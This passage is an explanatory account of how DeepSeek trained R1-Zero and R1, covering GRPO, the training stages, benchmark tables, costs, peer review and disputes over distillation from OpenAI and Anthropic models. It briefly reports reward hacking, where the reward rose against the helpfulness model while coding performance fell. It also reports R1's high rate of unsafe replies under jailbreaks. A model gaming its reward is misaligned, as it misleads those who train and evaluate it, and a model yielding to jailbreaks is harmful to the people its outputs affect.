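GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that developers had commonly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both use the same clipped comparison between the current and old models, but PPO also trains a value model alongside the main one to predict the reward of an unfinished answer. In PPO, an answer has a positive advantage if its reward is higher than predicted. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of the group.

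The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory and computation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the developer has to keep two sets of model weights in memory, the current model and the reference, instead of three. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, because it compares each answer only with the others in its group.

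Long chains of thought also make the value model's task harder. It has to predict success from partial text, with a real reward only at the end, and the reasoning model may later contradict what it has written. A model that has made a mistake by token 2,000 may still correct it by token 5,000. DeepSeek had run into much the same problem in its tree search.

PPO and GRPO also handle the penalty for drift differently. PPO normally subtracts it from the reward at every token, so a longer answer accumulates a larger penalty. DeepSeek wanted the model to be free to write long answers and suspected that the accumulated penalty could discourage them. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, separate from the reward.

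GRPO may not have been necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two algorithms on MATH using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a much smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close once DeepSeek raised one of them, λ, from 0.95 to 1.0. This setting controls how quickly the influence of the final reward fades for earlier tokens. At 0.95, the reward's direct weight falls by 5% per token, so 100 tokens before the end it is down to 0.6%, and the calculation relies on the value model for the rest. At 1.0, the weight does not fade. The default was therefore a poor fit for long answers, and a rival who noticed this could have used PPO, though it would have required more memory and tuning. The comparison covers only one small model on one task, but GRPO's own developers ran it and had little reason to favor PPO.

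### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. With 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Guo and colleagues describe the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. They list fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions in *DeepSeek-R1*, so the list probably does not match the set used for this run.

Per-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%. OpenAI had reported 74.4% and 83.3% for o1 on the same measures. The ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3 is the best comparison for judging the training itself, because DeepSeek made it from the same base model by conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

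| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024, pass@1 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% |

The gains are largest in contest mathematics and small in repairing real software. R1-Zero matched o1 in some subjects but not in programming, where its Codeforces rating was well below the 1,673 that OpenAI had reported for o1.

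DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data could have included the 2024 AIME problems, because its knowledge cutoff is July 2024, after those exams. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with the test questions, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases. The 2024 CNMO, the Chinese national high-school olympiad, took place after the cutoff, so the base model's training data could not have included its problems. R1-Zero's score on them was twice DeepSeek-V3's.

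The January 2025 preprint gives R1-Zero lower scores on AIME 2024 (71.0% instead of 77.9%) and GPQA Diamond (73.3% instead of 75.8%), but the same scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The AIME score with voting is also 86.7% in both versions. This is equivalent to 26 of the 30 questions, and two different versions of the model could easily reach the same total. Per attempt, R1-Zero was 3.4 points behind o1 on AIME in the preprint and is 3.5 points ahead in the current version. Either gap is worth about one question, so R1-Zero is roughly level with o1 on this test in both versions.

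DeepSeek also tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH by difficulty. On the three easiest of the five levels, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the fourth level it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on the hardest from about 55% to 90%. One would expect this pattern from GRPO, since questions that the model nearly always gets right contribute little further training.

### Longer answers and second thoughts

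R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek did not reward length, but when longer solutions, with more checking or a second approach, were right more often than short ones, they received positive advantages more often, and the model became more likely to write that way.

Until step 8,200, DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length during training entirely to the model's own adaptation, but the old limit must have discouraged some long chains of reasoning that would have reached the right answer, because a solution cut off before its conclusion cannot earn the accuracy reward. The model learned to use the extra room, but its developers decided when to provide it, and that decision contributed to the final score.

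R1-Zero's answers also came to include more words that suggest reflection. Three experts listed ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek found that R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often by the end of the run as at the start. This is weaker evidence of a new habit than it seems, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any prose. If the figures are counts per answer, longer answers alone would also produce much of the increase.

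The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek interpreted this as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. However, the sharp rise came very close to the change in the length limit, and DeepSeek did not repeat the training with a constant limit to test whether that change caused it.

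The best-known example of R1-Zero rechecking its own work comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The published extract ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model solved the problem. DeepSeek presented the moment as a striking product of reinforcement learning, but other researchers have disputed whether the behaviour was new or already present in the base model.

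### What R1-Zero did badly

R1-Zero was a poor product despite its high scores. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek thinks this probably happened because most of the base model's training text was in those two languages. The reward did not discourage mixing them, since a mixed-language solution with the right answer received the same reward as a clear one.

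Its reasoning was also hard to read. The format reward ensured the reasoning sat between the right tags, but nothing rewarded the model for making it easy to follow. R1-Zero then typically gave only the final answer, without the short explanation a user would want.

The training was also narrow, which shows most clearly on tasks with no single right answer. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its reply, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, against 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares replies to general requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%. R1-Zero was weak even at some programming tasks, scoring 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, against 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had gone through the supervised fine-tuning that R1-Zero skipped, and the gaps in these scores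 show how much an assistant's ordinary usefulness depends on that step.

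## From R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1: training stages, results and cost

DeepSeek released R1 alongside R1-Zero on 20 January 2025. R1 was the version for users, and its training had to preserve R1-Zero's skill at hard problems while fixing its mixed languages, unreadable reasoning and weak performance on everyday requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using each twice. It also published scores for three intermediate models, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, which show what improved and what worsened at each stage.

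| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reinforcement learning on reasoning) | Dev3 (fine-tuning on 800,000 examples) | R1 (reinforcement learning with preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
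| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

### The cold start

DeepSeek first made a small set of long reasoning examples that a person could follow. It collected thousands of varied questions, had R1-Zero answer each several times, and kept only answers that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 then cleaned up the text, translated the reasoning into the question's language where necessary, and wrote the short worked solution that R1-Zero usually left out.

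Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning in the first person because users find that more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid patterns in the reasoning "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's conversational style is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

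Fine-tuning on these examples produced Dev1, which followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, so the lower score does not mean that fine-tuning damaged R1-Zero's abilities. The base model had solved 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand examples therefore raised it most of the way to R1-Zero's score without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small size of the dataset.

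### Reinforcement learning with a language reward

DeepSeek next trained Dev1 with GRPO, using the same group size and number of questions per step as for R1-Zero. It added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the chain for an English question has 2,000 words and 200 of them are Chinese, this reward is 0.9. When all 16 answers to a question are correct and properly formatted, only the language reward differs between them, so it alone determines which answers training makes more likely.

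DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward, but its language consistency held steady with it. The reward left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score to make the model's text readable.

The resulting model, Dev2, regained 15 of the 19 lost points on AIME and improved at programming. Its AlpacaEval score rose by only 5.7 points, which makes sense because a model learns little about writing well from rewards for correct answers.

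### Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate training data through rejection sampling, which meant generating several answers to each reasoning question and keeping only the correct ones. For some of the new questions, a simple program could not reliably match answers to the reference answers, so DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare them. It also filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming.

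Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3 and added examples of program repair and web development. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but a message like "hello" got a direct reply. The whole set of about 800,000 examples averages 5,355 tokens per example, or about 4.3 billion in total, roughly 0.03% of the amount used to pretrain the base model.

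DeepSeek again started from V3-Base, so Dev3 had no reinforcement learning of its own. It still scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. At this stage, training on text written by one model was enough to give another model nearly all of its ability in contest mathematics. DeepSeek used the same examples to train the smaller R1 models. Dev3 also gained 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, which DeepSeek credits partly to the added software examples.

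### Reinforcement learning with preferences

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps. Reasoning questions kept their rule-based rewards, and for the last 400 steps DeepSeek mixed in general requests, scored by two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner. The helpfulness model scored only the final reply, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, and this model scored both the chain of thought and the final reply.

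DeepSeek had avoided learned graders for reasoning because of reward hacking, and it ran into the problem here. When it trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so it limited the preference rewards to those 400 steps.

This stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6% to 92.3%. Both tests use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write replies that language-model judges score highly. Votes by people are better evidence that R1 was pleasant to use. On the website Chatbot Arena, users choose between two anonymous replies. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

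At this stage the AIME score improved marginally, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. DeepSeek nonetheless describes the improvements in both mathematics and code as marginal.

R1 did not fully regain R1-Zero's performance on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, finishing 9 points lower on the first and 4 points lower on the second. DeepSeek does not explain the gap. One possible cause is the limit on response length, which was 65,536 tokens late in R1-Zero's training but stayed at 32,768 for Dev2. The language reward and the rewritten reasoning could also have lowered the scores.

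### R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. This version was harder to match than the model OpenAI had described in September, which scored 74.4% on AIME. Ten tests have scores for both R1 and o1-1217.

| Test | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
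| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP (questions about long passages) | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Each model leads on five tests, but R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 4 points on GPQA Diamond, 8 on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. R1 can fairly be said to have matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but "matched" is too strong a word for the models' overall performance.

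Much of the SimpleQA gap probably has little to do with reasoning, because DeepSeek's ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, was already 13 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o (24.9% to 38.2%). Training more plausibly explains the deficit on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running a project's tests takes a long time and slows the whole process. The tie on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from Anthropic, scored higher than both at 50.8%.

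Small differences in the table mean little. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China, and the two companies may have used different prompts and testing software. The 0.6-point lead on AIME also amounts to less than a fifth of one question.

DeepSeek also tested the models on newer problems that could not have been in their training data. On AIME 2025, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 3.3. R1 also solved 61.8% of 366 problems from other 2024 contests, using about 8,800 thinking tokens per problem. It was weaker in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory.

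### What the $294,000 covers

In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in the supplement to the peer-reviewed paper. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 processors and assumed a rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

| Work | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 processors for about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 processors for about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
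| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two-thirds of this went on R1-Zero, whose direct contribution to R1 was the raw text for a few thousand cold-start examples. By DeepSeek's accounting, the rest of the process cost $92,000. Later developers could skip the expense of R1-Zero. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after the release, predicted that most would, because R1 and other open models could now generate the examples.

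The largest cost missing from the $300,000 figure is that of the base model, which Scientific American puts at about $6 million, some 20 times the cost of the reasoning training. The magazine nevertheless credits DeepSeek in the article's subtitle with making the model "for $300,000", although that amount covers only the reasoning training, the last part of the work.

The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preliminary experiments. The company tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME because they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It later used a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 processors to prepare for the large runs. The total also excludes the abandoned work on tree search and process reward models, the salaries of researchers and annotators, and the cost of buying the hardware. A developer that already had V3-Base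 and knew the method would therefore pay roughly $294,000 to rent processors for the successful runs.

At the time, the price to users mattered more to competitors than the training cost. Interconnects reported that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, and suggested that OpenAI had been able to charge so much partly because it had no competition.

### What DeepSeek did not publish

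DeepSeek released the parameters of R1 and R1-Zero and the code for running them. The licence lets anyone modify the models and train other models on their output. DeepSeek did not release the training code, so a developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to write it from DeepSeek's description.

The first version of the paper left out much of that description. Interconnects complained that it omitted the exact rewards, the training data and the software for large-scale reinforcement learning. The revised version adds the reward formulas, many training settings and an outline of the software. It still omits the number of steps in R1's first round of reinforcement learning and the exact number of cold-start examples.

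The training data is the largest gap in what DeepSeek has published. In the revised paper of January 2026, DeepSeek states that it has released its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data "to the public at xxx", but does not fill in the address. It had given the data to the journal's referees as an attachment. Readers get only counts, prompts, a few examples and some information about sources, such as 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, written for Springer Nature Communities by a published critic of the paper, compares this to reporting a chemical experiment without naming the reagents. It also objects that DeepSeek did not explain how it collected the data or whether copyright covers it.

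The length of R1-Zero's training run implies about 208,000 distinct questions, but DeepSeek's data table lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, and the text mentions 8,000 more on fixing bugs. Adding all 78,000 general requests, which R1-Zero's rule-based rewards could not have scored, still gives only 166,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it lists, but it has not published an explanation for the difference.

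### Peer review

*Nature* published the paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added detail about the kinds of training data and safety. It also denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models.

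In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 was seriously vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. Adding jailbreaks to harmful questions raised R1's share of unsafe replies from 25.2% to 85.9%, while o1's rose from 9.0% to 12.1%. An external filter in DeepSeek's own service reduced R1's figure to 4.3%, but the downloadable model comes without it. DeepSeek describes R1's built-in safety as moderate overall and comparable to GPT-4o's, which fits the results for plain questions but not those for jailbreaks, where GPT-4o gave unsafe replies 30.4% of the time.

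One referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, welcomed the disclosure but doubted the claims about reasoning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he argues that rewarding the final answer cannot establish that the preceding text records how the model reached it, because the reward also reinforces dead ends. His objection applies to DeepSeek's account of self-reflection, not to R1's scores. That account is harder to defend for R1 than for R1-Zero, because the cold start trained R1 to imitate reasoning that people had edited.

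## Distillation of reasoning into other models

With Dev3, DeepSeek had shown that a large base model could gain most of R1-Zero's ability in contest mathematics by imitating 800,000 examples. It used the same examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and released the fine-tuned models alongside R1. In this method, called distillation, a "student" model trains on text written by a stronger "teacher".

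### How distillation works

The developer starts with questions that have known answers. The teacher model answers each one several times, writing out its chain of thought, and a program or another model discards the wrong answers. The student model trains on the rest by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, learning to predict the teacher's reasoning and answer one token at a time. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the students went through the examples two or three times. Mathematics and programming made up three-quarters of those examples and, because their solutions are long, about 92% of the text.

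In the older, stricter sense of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. DeepSeek instead describes fine-tuning the student on text the teacher has generated. Customers of a closed model usually receive only text, so DeepSeek's success with this method meant that they might be able to copy the model too.

Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning, mainly because the student doesn't have to find the solutions. Under GRPO, a model has to write its answers one token after another, and a small model often learns nothing from a hard question because all 16 of its sampled answers are wrong. In distillation the text already exists, so the processors can work on all the tokens of an example at once. The student also gets feedback on each token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score to an answer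 that may run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek did the compute-intensive search for good solutions once, when it trained the teacher, and any number of students can reuse the results.

The teacher tends to limit how good the student can become, because the examples include only problems that the teacher solved, by methods that it found, and the student never practises on anything harder. But a student can sometimes do better than its teacher. DeepSeek says in one place that R1 generated the examples, but its account of the data attributes the reasoning to Dev2. Dev3, which trained on those examples, scored 4 points higher than Dev2 on AIME. The difference is only about one question, but it makes sense, because discarding the wrong answers leaves text that is better than the teacher's average output.

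### The six distilled models

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
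| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |
| GPT-4o | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |

DeepSeek emphasizes the smallest model, which can run on a laptop and scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. But it leads GPT-4o only in mathematics and in contest programming on Codeforces. On LiveCodeBench the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about half as high as GPT-4o, and on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options yields 25%, it scored 33.8%. A small model can learn the procedures of contest mathematics from a few hundred thousand worked solutions, but it has much less capacity to store the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

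Increasing model size helped less among the larger models. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 27 points on AIME, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the choice of starting model may matter as much as size in this range.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

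To compare distillation with direct reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also took Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, with no examples from a teacher. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, so the model generated over five million answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME, about level with Alibaba's early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, at 50.0%. The distilled model scored 72.6%, and it also beat the model trained directly by reinforcement learning by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond.

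For a developer with a fixed budget and access to a good teacher, this result shows that distillation is the better choice. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do for a model of this size, because DeepSeek reports only one run, with nearly the same settings as for a model 20 times larger. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It did not apply reinforcement learning to its six student models, although it expected that doing so would raise their scores substantially, and left that work to others.

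### Training on text from o1

In November 2024, two months before R1, Huang, Zou and colleagues tried distillation with OpenAI's models as the teacher in Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey*. The project's first report had described a laborious tree search that produced 327 training examples. Part 2 replaced the search with text from o1's API.

The researchers began with olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model, on these solutions, which accustomed it to writing at length. They then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long chains of thought distilled from o1. They used no reinforcement learning, search or grader.

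| Model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens on AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 8,016 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 9,083 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 9,903 | 90.0% |

The paper's title claims that the model surpassed o1-preview, but on AIME it did so by one problem. OpenAI's average for o1-preview was 44.6%, or 13.4 problems, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. That was still remarkable for a university group using only supervised fine-tuning, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The results caption refers to "the distilled O1-mini model". If o1-mini was the teacher, the student solved eight fewer problems than it did.

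In a separate experiment, the group fine-tuned a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model on 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in English and Chinese, made from about 5,000 of the o1 samples. Its score on one test of open-ended requests rose from 77.2% to 87.2%. Its SimpleQA score barely changed, but its scores fell from 69.1% to 62.7% on a Chinese test of factual accuracy and from 92.0% to 86.5% on one of three safety tests. The model answered more reflectively after fine-tuning but had learned no new facts, and it had apparently lost a little of its safety training.

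Huang and colleagues published their distillation work partly as a warning. They believed that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it, which made it hard to tell who had discovered anything. They also argued that a field relying on distillation would be stuck below the level of its teacher models, and that young researchers would learn to write prompts for other people's models instead of working from first principles. They did not fully disclose how they had distilled o1 themselves, citing OpenAI's terms of use. Their concern about undisclosed copying has held up much better than their fear of stagnation, which looks overstated now because two months later DeepSeek published a method that needed no teacher model.

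### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied to *Nature*'s referees that it had trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally add text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

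That admission doesn't explain R1's reasoning. The base model's knowledge stops in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the answers on those pages would have come from ordinary models such as GPT-4. To rule out earlier exposure to text from a reasoning model, DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's conventionally trained version scored 7.9%. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning works without a teacher model, though 22.3% is far below R1's score. The test also can't show what went into R1's own fine-tuning data.

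Outside experts mostly accept the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that it was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. DeepSeek has not published its training data, which could settle much of the question.

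OpenAI made a broader charge in February 2026, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The accusation comes from a competitor, and even if true, it does not establish that R1, released a year earlier, depended on those outputs.

### Anthropic's accusations

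The most detailed public accusations appeared on 23 February 2026 in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, said three Chinese companies had breached its terms by using Claude to improve their own models.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
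| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had observed. It also said it had traced DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers and had seen MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post summarises this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

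Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response, and that Moonshot had later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. It also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Grading trains the student on the stronger model's judgement, but it isn't distillation in the usual sense because the student does not imitate the grader's text.

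DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the total exchanges. If each exchange held 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens, roughly a third of the text it used to train its R1 student models. That is enough to be useful in fine-tuning, but Anthropic did not say which DeepSeek model, if any, had trained on it.

None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed reported the charges. Fortune (2026) treated the charges as allegations in a dispute over where standard industry practice ends. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" when a company applies it to its own models, and bases its complaint on the breach of its terms and on national security. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*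 (2026) points out that American developers could face a similar complaint because they trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for one of its models. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so that case involved no closed service.

### Later company and government action

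*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that in late June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Three weeks later, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside cyber operations and fraud, and mentioned one case involving its most capable class of models.

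American companies have pledged to work together against the practice. China rejects the claims and, according to Tom's Hardware, has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses those claims as a pretext to contain Chinese developers.

The US government has done little about distillation so far. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not responded to the allegations by adding developers of Chinese open-weight models to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was before Congress, and Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

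Five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models and recommending penalties for illicit extraction. The public evidence about R1 supports a much weaker claim. DeepSeek has published its reinforcement learning method, and other groups have reproduced its main effect.

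### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) finds weak evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs can let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

The evidence on how much distillation saves comes from examples that measure compute, training data or model size, which are hard to convert into one another. For the models distilled from R1, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, which suggests that the figure depends mostly on the choice of test. Across broader sets of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch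 AI treats as distilled from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI adds four caveats. Small students lose ability, as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model did. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling facts. The leading companies can keep their best models private or choose their customers. And a developer who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also says in a note that DeepSeek's students learned from R1's token probabilities, which conflicts with DeepSeek's description. If DeepSeek is right, the example is more relevant to copying through a paid service, where customers usually get only text.

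### Hidden chains of thought as a defence

OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. Hiding it does make distillation harder, because final answers and short summaries leave out the checking and backtracking that a student model is supposed to learn.

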